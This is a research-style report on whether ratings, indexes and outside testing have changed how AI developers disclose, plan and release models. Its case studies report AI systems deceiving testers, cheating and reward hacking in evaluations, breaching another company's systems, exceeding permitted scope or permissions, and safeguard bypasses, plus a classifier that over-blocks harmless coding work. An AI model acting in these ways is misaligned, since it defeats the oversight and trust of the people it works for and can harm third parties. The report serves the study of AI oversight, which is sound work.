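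Several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they used to train their models. Others clarified how they enforced their usage policies, or stated that they had not used human labour to create training data. For three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, newly disclosed information accounted for roughly half their points. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

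The index very probably caused much of this disclosure. The information appeared in documents the index team had requested, and only seven months passed between the two editions, which left little time for other causes. Some companies might have published the same facts later anyway. It is unclear whether the grades mattered, because a questionnaire without scores might have produced many of the same answers. To separate the effect of the grades from the effect of the request, the team would have had to ask some companies for reports without ranking them.

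The same influence appeared on a smaller scale in 2025. After the team sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. The average score rose by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. The indicators stayed the same and the exchange took only a few months, so few outside events could explain the rise. But some of the points came from correcting the scorers' mistakes or applying the criteria more consistently, which did not make any company more open.

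The index may also have affected developers through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition influenced the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. If so, the index could change the behaviour of every developer those rules cover, including ones it never scored. Comparing scored with unscored developers would miss this effect.

#### The fall in 2025

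In 2025 the average score fell by 17 points, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The new ones were often stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities. Now it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately improved in the later stages of training, so a company that published the same description in both years could lose the point. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking only for the five largest sources of each type of data. Exame also warns readers to treat the fall with care because the criteria changed.

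The set of companies changed too. xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, scored 14 each, and without them the average would have been about 45. But established companies also lost points. Mistral's score fell by 37, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. Mistral and Anthropic had both stopped submitting reports, so the team had to search for the information itself. That may explain part of Mistral's fall, but Anthropic's score fell much less than those of Meta and OpenAI, which did submit reports.

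Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Fewer companies described the stages of training and what each was for. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed. These examples support the direction of that claim, but nobody can say how much of the 17-point drop reflects greater secrecy.

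Individual companies' scores over the three editions are also hard to interpret. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66 and Amazon from 12 to 39. Among the six companies scored every time, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to fifth. Embarrassment may have motivated the companies at the bottom to improve, but regression to the mean would also have narrowed the gap between high and low scorers, and new indicators can reverse the ranking even if no company changes its conduct.

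Companies also became less willing to take part. Of the 19 developers contacted for the 2024 edition, 14 submitted reports, but only 7 of 23 did so for the next one. One company that declined told the team it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. More companies would probably have taken part if they had lost many customers or much investment by not submitting a report.

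The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions about a model before buying it. Both explanations fit the evidence on company ratings, where it seemed to matter whether an audience could reward or punish a company. However, Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

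### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In the four editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, no company has earned more than a C+.

| Developer | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
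| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Five of the original six companies improved their grades between the first and second editions. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the first grades appeared, AI companies had promised governments to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did so, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Publishing a framework raises a company's grade, so part of the improvement may have come from the promise in Seoul.

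After that, progress almost stopped. The average score of the seven companies graded in both July 2025 and July 2026 rose from 1.40 to 1.47, a small gain given that adjacent grades are about 0.3 apart. Six of the seven gained slightly, and xAI lost 0.58. Any pressure the grades put on developers that year did little to raise their scores overall.

Even these small changes may partly reflect changes in the grading. Only four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also graded companies in July 2025. The institute had also moved its lobbying indicator out of the governance category. Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from a D+ to an F for governance, and they may have stopped getting credit there for not lobbying against safety laws, without changing anything about how they were run.

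#### What happened to the advice of July 2025

Companies' responses to the graders' advice are a better measure of influence than their overall grades. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave each company specific advice, which it said would raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". The last column of the table shows what the institute reported about the same companies a year later.

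| Developer | Advice in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its whistleblowing policy; explain how its tests relate to particular risks | Solid tests, but danger thresholds still need numbers; the institute did not repeat the whistleblowing advice |
| OpenAI | Rebuild its safety teams; preserve the non-profit's role in governance | Broad testing, but leaders can still overrule the Safety Advisory Group |
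| Google DeepMind | Publish its whistleblowing policy and tests of models without safeguards; invest more in outside tests; coordinate safety and policy staff | Better grade for risk assessment, but public-policy positions still conflict with safety promises |
| xAI | Publish risk tests and its whistleblowing policy; strengthen its draft safety framework | Fuller framework, but large gaps in testing and no procedure linking thresholds to release decisions |
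| Meta | Spend more on safety research; publish risk tests and its whistleblowing policy | More detailed framework; reasonable whistleblowing policy, undermined by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company |
| Z.ai | Publish risk tests and the framework it promised in Seoul | No published framework; still an F for risk assessment |
| DeepSeek | Fix its weakness to prompts that bypass safeguards; publish risk tests and a framework | No published framework; still an F for risk assessment |

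The institute also asked every company for a first concrete plan to control AI systems at least as capable as humans. According to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), reviewers found in December that none had a robust strategy. By July 2026, OpenAI's grade for this category had risen from an F to a D+, and the institute credited several companies with constructive attempts. Its reviewers still called these efforts "entirely inadequate".

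Companies most clearly followed the advice on safety frameworks, where they also had legal reasons to act. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice that requires a framework. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they fail to follow it. Meta and xAI therefore had reasons to improve their frameworks even if they did not care about their grades.

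The institute also told two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, to publish frameworks, and neither did. Either legal duties matter more than grades, or American companies care more than Chinese ones about an American institute's opinion. Mistral makes the legal explanation less convincing, because it is based in the European Union and had not published a full framework by the summer of 2026 either. But the institute had never graded Mistral before, so companies may respond when they face both a law and a grade. Five companies with different home countries and business models are too few to settle the question.

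Other kinds of scrutiny can change a developer's practice before graders do, as press coverage did with whistleblowing policies. The institute told four companies to match OpenAI, which had published its full policy only after the press revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company.

#### Surveys and pledges to pause

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, thinks the survey has had more influence than the grades suggest. He told Axios that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). He added that more than half of them now answered it, after showing little or no interest at first.

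Tegmark may know about conversations that outsiders can't observe, but he also has an interest in the institute's success. Five of the eight companies in the index took part in December 2025, and five of nine did in July 2026, so the early growth in participation had levelled off. Participation is also weak evidence that a company has become safer, because answering takes so little effort.

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model could be very expensive to keep, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from theirs. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition, Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The grades did not prevent the retreat. Without them, the companies might have weakened their promises sooner or further, but nobody can observe that.

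The grades may also have done little to discourage companies from weakening their safety pledges. All four companies received a better grade for their safety frameworks in July 2026 than in July 2025. Anthropic rose from a C to a B-, OpenAI from a C to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C and Meta from a D+ to a C-. The reviewers sharply criticised the weaker pledges, but the companies had also described their procedures in more detail, which seems to have affected the grades more. A manager who read only the grades could conclude that a more detailed framework with weaker pledges was an improvement.

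#### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the institute's method penalises open models. Mistral's customers can add whatever safety controls their work requires. The company also argued that it is dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models limit those companies' power because outsiders can examine the models.

Part of this objection is reasonable. One of the institute's indicators is whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by training a model further, and a company that releases a model's weights has little control over that. A customer's own safeguards may also make a system safer without improving Mistral's grade.

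Open weights can explain only some of Mistral's low grade from the institute. The company could still have published a full safety framework and answered the survey, and Alibaba, which also lets users download its models, earned a better grade. Mistral also lost 37 points in an edition of Stanford's transparency index that assessed Medium 3, which users could reach only through Mistral's online service, so open weights don't explain its failure to disclose information about that model.

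### Checking promises against documents

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, examined safety frameworks more closely than the institute does. They scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

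Companies could therefore have improved a great deal by copying one another's practices. The room for improvement was largest in governance, where the median company scored 20% but a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for managing risk. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising Google DeepMind to appoint one.

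Stelling and colleagues expect public scores to encourage improvement by affecting companies' reputations, but they did not test this. They also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. Their criteria measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. Their results broadly agree with the institute's, but this is not independent confirmation, because SaferAI also analysed the safety frameworks for the institute's July 2025 edition.

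In 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as safety testing, watermarks and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

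The study shows how much evidence of compliance companies had published, but not whether the commitments changed their conduct. There was no earlier score for comparison. The automated part of the search covered activities from the beginning of 2023, months before the first companies signed in July, so a company could receive credit for something it was already doing. Some companies may also have kept promises without publishing proof. The researchers recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment.

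Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wan and colleagues later found that 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed their security measures, and they say the index led some companies to do so. IBM seems to be one of them. It had no points for this commitment at the end of 2024 but earned the corresponding point in the 2025 index, for which it submitted a report. Meta also submitted a report but didn't earn the point.

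An outside request plausibly led IBM to disclose information about its security. It is less clear that its security improved, because the company could have described measures it had used for years. The two studies also set different requirements, so a more lenient test could partly explain a change in score.

In another case, six large developers appear to have ignored outside advice. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, had called for better safeguards when other businesses build products on developers' models, including a way for users to report problems, tools for filtering harmful content and standard transparency reports. Six months later, it checked the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. According to its *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, none had made the recommended changes.

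An organisation that wanted to exaggerate its influence would not publish this result, although it could use the result to argue for regulation. The result shows that publishing sensible advice and checking on it later is not always enough to change what developers do. But six months may have been too short for companies to build new tools, and the original report made recommendations without ranking the companies, so its failure doesn't show that rankings fail.

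### Investment and safety spending

No study shows that a published grade has changed how much an AI developer invests or how much it spends on safety. The evidence that grades affect what developers disclose is much stronger, particularly for the 2024 transparency index, but disclosing a fact about how a model was trained costs far less than training it differently.

Some of the institute's advice in July 2025 concerned spending. It told Meta to invest significantly more in technical safety research, Google DeepMind to invest more in outside tests, and OpenAI to rebuild the safety teams it had lost. But neither Meta nor OpenAI gave the institute a headcount in 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether they followed the advice or measure the grades' effect on safety staffing.

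To collect some of the missing figures, the transparency index includes questions about what a model cost to build and how a company divides computing power among its teams. In 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed the cost of their models. IBM put its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, and Writer put its model at $7 million to $8 million. Neither breakdown has a separate line for safety. Even if every company published such figures from now on, researchers would still lack those from before the ratings began.

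Published evidence cannot show whether grades affect spending. A poor grade could have helped a safety team win a larger budget without any public record of it. It is also possible that no executive has ever changed a budget because of a grade.

### Ratings launched in December 2026

Two more safety ratings appeared on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a tracker with 17 sets of tests, 12 of which it developed with NVIDIA. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. The best models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, did this between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models performed worst.

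The other was the Artificial Analysis ranking of how well models refuse harmful requests. Both are too new to have had a measurable effect on developers. They could eventually provide better evidence than letter grades, because they test how models behave and researchers can repeat the tests on later models.

Changes to the tests could spoil the comparison, as they did for the transparency index. Artificial Analysis began by testing for harms that almost everyone condemns and plans to add more ambiguous ones, along with more sophisticated attempts to get around safeguards. A model could then score lower than its predecessor despite being safer. To find out whether developers have improved, someone will have to keep running the original tests from December 2026.

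## Whether outside tests have changed model releases

A grade covers a company's conduct over months, but a release is a single event. OpenAI launched GPT-5 once, in August 2025, after outside bodies had tested it, so researchers can't compare that launch with one in which the same model went untested. Difference-in-differences is little use here because it needs many companies or many dates. Researchers have to use process tracing instead, which means reconstructing what happened and asking at each step whether events would have gone the same way without the testers.

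### Four questions about one release

1. When did the outsiders test the model, when did they report, and when did the developer decide?
2. Did the developer already know what they found?
3. What changed: the date, the people who got access, the safeguards, or nothing?
4. Would something else have been enough to cause the change?

Dates can rule out a test as the cause of a decision if the developer first heard about the finding after deciding. Testers often share problems as they find them, so a developer may act on a finding weeks before the report appears.

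A developer that already knew about a fault would probably have repaired it anyway. Let *q* be the chance that the developer's own staff would have found the fault before launch, and suppose that they repair every fault they find. Then

chance that the outside finding made the difference = 1 − *q*.

If outsiders report 12 faults and the developer had a 75% chance of catching each one itself, the testers deserve credit for about three of the 12 repairs. Outsiders can't measure that chance, but a dated internal record of a particular fault would settle whether the developer had already found it. The developer's word is weaker evidence, because a company might say it already knew in order to look competent, or say the testers surprised it in order to advertise the partnership.

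Sometimes a release doesn't change after outside testing, which doesn't always count against the testers, because a developer has no reason to alter its plans if they find nothing serious. When a release does change, but a government order, an incident or an internal test would have been enough to change it, the outside testers may have contributed to the decision without determining it.

### Apollo Research and an early Claude Opus 4

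In the spring of 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that Apollo found this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other advanced model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when testers asked follow-up questions. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or internally.

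Anthropic launched the finished model on May 22, 2025, and published Apollo's advice with it. Fortune (2025) reported the advice two days later. Apollo had tested an earlier version, and Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it, so the launch doesn't by itself show that Anthropic ignored Apollo.

Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its staff had already seen. It attributed most of the problem to the early version's willingness to obey harmful instructions from whoever was setting the model up. While investigating, staff found they had accidentally left out a set of training examples about such instructions. Restoring the examples was not enough, so the company also had to make several other changes to the training.

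The final model behaved better in Anthropic's own tests. In one set, the company asked the model to run apps that would deceive their users, such as a medical advice service selling sham products. Early versions almost always agreed, while the final version agreed about as rarely as previous Claude models. But when the final model launched, nobody had repeated Apollo's tests on it. Anthropic inferred from similar tests that it would behave roughly like other models on the market.

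Apollo's advice probably did not cause the repair. Anthropic says its staff had already seen the same behaviour, though it is the only source for this. The company also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, since a model that obeys almost any harmful instruction is hard to sell to businesses. There is no sign that the advice delayed the launch, but it may have added urgency, and it gave the public a frank description of the early version. Repeating Apollo's tests would have shown whether the repair worked on them, but not whether Apollo's advice had led to it.

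### Faults that government testers found

The best evidence that outside tests change releases comes from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models and the safeguards around them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on September 12, 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the UK institute began in May 2025 to attack the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. It continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and the August launch of GPT-5. The testers saw unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also gave them models with some protections removed and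 switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two sides met about once a week. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again.

The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the classifiers, the automated systems that look for dangerous content. The timing fits well with the reports having caused these changes, because testing started two months before the first launch and the repairs followed particular findings. OpenAI might have found some of the weaknesses through its three other testing campaigns, which took more than 5,000 hours in total, but it probably would not have found all of them in time.

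CAISI's best-known result, also from the summer of 2025, concerns the repair of a released product more than a decision to release one. Its team used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the version that OpenAI had released. The team found two security faults that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. At first, even CAISI's experts thought the faults were useless to an attacker. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. The quick fix and the difficulty of the discovery suggest that OpenAI had not known about the faults, so *q* was probably low.

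Anthropic's account is similar. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both bodies tested several versions of the company's classifiers before it launched Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, kept testing afterwards, and found weaknesses in both periods. Anthropic patched some of them, and one finding led it to restructure its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only that fault. The redesign is stronger evidence of influence than a patch, because it takes more work and a company has less reason to do it for show. However, Anthropic does not date the faults, so outsiders can't tell whether the redesign came before or after a particular launch.

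The assessors confirm parts of these accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it worked with both companies and had deep access, including to tools and safeguard details that are not public, but it leaves the companies to describe the repairs. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, goes further and attributes concrete security improvements to CAISI's evaluations, but it also refers readers to the companies for details. The UK institute's view that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger is available only in OpenAI's words.

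The accounts include specific findings, specific repairs and some awkward admissions, so outside testers very likely changed the safeguards on some models before release. But both sides want these voluntary partnerships to continue, so neither has much reason to publicise a test that achieved nothing. Neither company reports that a finding delayed a launch, and OpenAI says it deliberately did not tie the UK institute's work to a particular launch.

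### GPT-5.6 and findings without a visible effect

Some outside tests have produced unwelcome results without visibly changing a release. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises tests that the UK institute, METR and Apollo ran on Sol, the model's most capable version.

Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The UK institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. The institute also caught Sol trying to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR detected so much cheating that it did not consider its main measurement of Sol's ability robust. Apollo did not find a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming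 in Sol than in earlier models.

OpenAI already knew much of this. It had classed Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own rules, and its own experiments had shown that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted. The company's cybersecurity classification is enough to explain why it launched Sol with cyber safeguards that, by its estimate, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones.

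OpenAI did restrict access at first, but it gives a different reason. It says it showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, then began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Officials may have drawn on outside tests when they made the request, though OpenAI does not mention any.

The outside tests might have mattered more if their results had been worse. METR, for example, judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, so this launch doesn't show whether OpenAI would have held the model back if METR had concluded the opposite.

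### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The most disruptive change to a release in 2026 began with an outside finding, though not one from a pre-release test. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everybody.

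A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon that people could get around Fable's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agrees that a report by Amazon researchers prompted the order, but says the reported method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

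Anthropic let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again after the government approved this on June 26, though Fortune (2026) noted that the approval did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the Commerce Secretary confirmed this, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days without it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

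Amazon's report alone would almost certainly not have taken Fable 5 off the market, though Anthropic might still have patched the weakness. On the day of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The 19-day withdrawal required a government order, which the report seems to have prompted. Amazon is also not a neutral assessor, since it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

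The pre-release tests seem to have had less effect on the launch than this one report. In the weeks before June 9, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a bypass that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic launched the model and later cited the tests to defend that decision. During the suspension, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. Its opinion may have helped persuade officials to lift the controls, but Anthropic does not claim that it did.

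The order also affected future testing. Anthropic promised to give designated government bodies more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign technical staff to work with those bodies. Because a dispute over a release led to more outside testing in this case, a researcher who later finds careful releases alongside extensive testing can't assume that the testing came first.

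### Restrictions that followed from developers' own findings

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's skill at finding security weaknesses. The company had worked with US government testers for well over a year by then, so they may have helped assess that skill. But Anthropic could also measure it itself, and the danger of criminals using the model is enough to explain the restriction.

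OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra for a similar reason. In August 2026, the company warned that Astra might cross OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Outside testers could have supplied some of the evidence, but OpenAI set the threshold and decided when Astra had reached it.

The closest case to a cancellation also followed a company's internal tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in those tests. Internal tests can therefore stop a release even when a company has a lot of money at stake.

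Outsiders may still have influenced all three decisions indirectly. By September OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and managers who expected more scrutiny may have taken a bad internal result more seriously than they would have a year earlier. A company that expects outside testers to find a problem also has more reason to look for it first. These effects are plausible, but they would involve no outside finding that a researcher could date.

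### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones reports that they had only two days at OpenAI's offices at first, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. METR published the findings on August 26.

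Most of OpenAI's known changes came before METR's report. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, which appeared by August 18, describes how the company used AI to sort almost all first security alerts and to search its systems for routes an attacker could take. OpenAI was also connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses. Its decision to slow the development of its most capable models also preceded the report. The breach alone is enough to explain these changes, since any company whose agents had attacked another business would want better security.

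The investigators could have influenced some of the August changes if they pointed out weaknesses during their visits. To credit the published report, a researcher would need to identify a change that addressed a specific finding and that OpenAI made after August 26 and had not already announced. The November agreements with embedded evaluators came after the report, but too many other events happened in between to attribute the agreements to it.

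A second incident shows that outside tests can cause problems. On July 25, the UK institute began a routine cyber test in an environment built to imitate real networks. OpenAI learned on August 3 that its models, and those of another developer, had in some cases gone beyond the test's permitted scope. OpenAI promised to work on monitoring, rules for stopping a test, and clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents. Those precautions could make outside testing safer, but they could also give testers less freedom to discover what a model will do.

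### The cases side by side

| Case | Timing | Did the developer already know? | What changed | Could something else explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo's advice came before launch | Largely, according to Anthropic | Training, with no known delay | Yes, Anthropic's own findings |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Tests and repairs ran through two launches | Probably not all of it | Safeguards | Only partly, through OpenAI's other tests |
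| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI attacked the released product | Apparently not | Two repairs within one business day | Nothing obvious |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Findings came before and after launches | Apparently not | Patches and one redesign | Only partly, through Anthropic's other tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No known outside finding came first | Yes | Access | Yes, the model's hacking skill |
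| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon's report came after launch | Not this method, but it expected narrow weaknesses | Access, then Fable's safeguards | Yes, the government's order, which followed the report |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Tests came before general release | Largely | Nothing visible because of the tests | Yes, a government request explains the limited preview |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI gave its warning in August | Yes | Access to cyber functions | Yes, OpenAI's own threshold |
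| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests came before the planned launch | Yes | Release shelved | Yes, the internal tests |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Most known changes came before METR's report | It knew of the breach, but perhaps not every detail | Security and pace of development | Yes, the breach |

### Repair, delay and cancellation

Outside findings led to fixes in several of these cases. In the three involving government testers in 2025, the developer probably would not have made all the same fixes without those findings. There is no clear evidence in any of the cases that a pre-release test by outsiders delayed or cancelled a public launch. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 both involved the government, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests it ran itself.

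We can't calculate from these cases how often outside tests lead to fixes. OpenAI says that "some" of the UK institute's reports led to each kind of repair, but it doesn't say how many led to none. Developers also choose which tests to describe, and they are more likely to publicise a fault they fixed than one they chose not to fix. If a developer fixed all three faults it published but ignored seven unpublished ones, the true rate would be only 30%.

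Outside tests probably delay releases more often than the public record suggests. If a company has not announced a launch date, it can postpone a model by ten days to address an outside finding and never explain why. It may not consider this a delay if the schedule already included time for repairs. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that outside tests never postpone a launch.

Outside tests will probably still lead to more repairs than delays. OpenAI needed one business day to fix the faults in ChatGPT Agent, while holding back a flagship model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars a week. A developer will usually repair a fault if it can do so before launch, and will consider a delay only if it can't. A tester who finds a fault early may therefore never cause a delay, and counting only delays would miss the tester's effect.

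### How long testers have and what they can see

Testers can prompt a repair without a delay only if there is time to find the fault, fix it and check the fix. If *T* is the number of days between the start of testing and the planned launch, this requires

days to find + days to repair + days to retest ≤ *T*.

If testers get a model three weeks before launch and take ten days to find a fault, the developer has time to spend five days repairing it and four retesting, with two days to spare. If the testers need 15 days to find the fault, the work takes 24 days in total. The developer must then launch three days late, skip most of the retest or release the model with a known fault.

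Some testers had roughly three weeks of access in 2025. The table shows the longest and the deepest access that any outside tester had to four flagship models before release, as recorded by the Future of Life Institute. "Unprotected" means a version without safety training or filters.

| Model | Longest access | Deepest access | Did outside tests finish before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
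| OpenAI's GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Unprotected | No |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Queries only, with filters off | Not stated |
| xAI's Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Unprotected | Yes |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Unprotected | Yes, for the tests of hacking and scheming |

These figures describe the most generous arrangement at each company, so many testers probably had less access. The institute found no information about outside tests of Meta's, DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models. Long access also doesn't guarantee influence. xAI gave a tester more than five weeks but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them what they found or whether xAI listened. Google DeepMind did not name its testers either, and its own staff judged how serious the testers' results were.

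A short testing period reduces the chance of finding rare faults more than common ones. If testers have a 1% chance of finding a particular fault each day, they have a 19% chance of finding it within three weeks (1 − 0.99²¹) and a 60% chance within 90 days. The UK institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards for about three months before GPT-5's launch, much longer than any outsider had access to the model itself, which may be one reason it found so much. OpenAI also concluded that ongoing work could yield more than a single test before launch.

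Deeper access saves testers time. Testers who can see how a safeguard works don't have to guess where to look, and those who start with an unprotected model can measure its capabilities before they try to get past the safeguards. Anthropic gave government testers the live scores that its classifiers assigned to each request, so they could see at once whether an attack was getting closer to success. A tester limited to ordinary queries might spend most of a three-week testing period learning the same things.

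The developer usually decides how long outside testers have. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of any assessment that uses their private information. The Frontier Model Forum says this influence can make results more useful, because developers can bring in assessors when and where their work will be most informative. It also notes that reviews of a test's design are most valuable early, when the developer can still change it. A company that wants to use outside findings would therefore invite testers before it has fixed the launch date. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators adequate time, but two weeks might be adequate for a minor update and far too short for a model with new abilities.

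## Whether the effect depends on who is already watching

Outside testers helped OpenAI and Anthropic repair their safeguards, but regulators, journalists and investors were already watching both companies. At a company that nobody watches, the same testers might achieve more, because they would find faults that everyone else had missed. In that case, testers and other monitors are substitutes. The testers might instead achieve less, because nobody would act on what they found, in which case the two are complements.

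### What one more monitor adds

Suppose that a developer has a fault and that each monitor has a chance *p* of finding it, regardless of what the others find. The *n* existing monitors all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A new monitor makes a difference only by finding a fault that all the others missed, so it raises the chance of detection by

*p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 20%, a new monitor adds 16 percentage points at a developer with one monitor, 6.6 points at a developer with five and 0.7 points at a developer with 15. The drop is much slower for obscure faults. If *p* is 2%, a new monitor adds 2 points when nobody else is watching and 1.5 points when 15 others are.

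The formula assumes monitors work independently. Raters who all read the same published safety framework will tend to miss the same things, so each new rater adds less than the formula predicts. An embedded evaluator may be the first outsider with any chance of finding a fault in a developer's internal systems, in which case *n* is zero for that fault, however many journalists cover the company.

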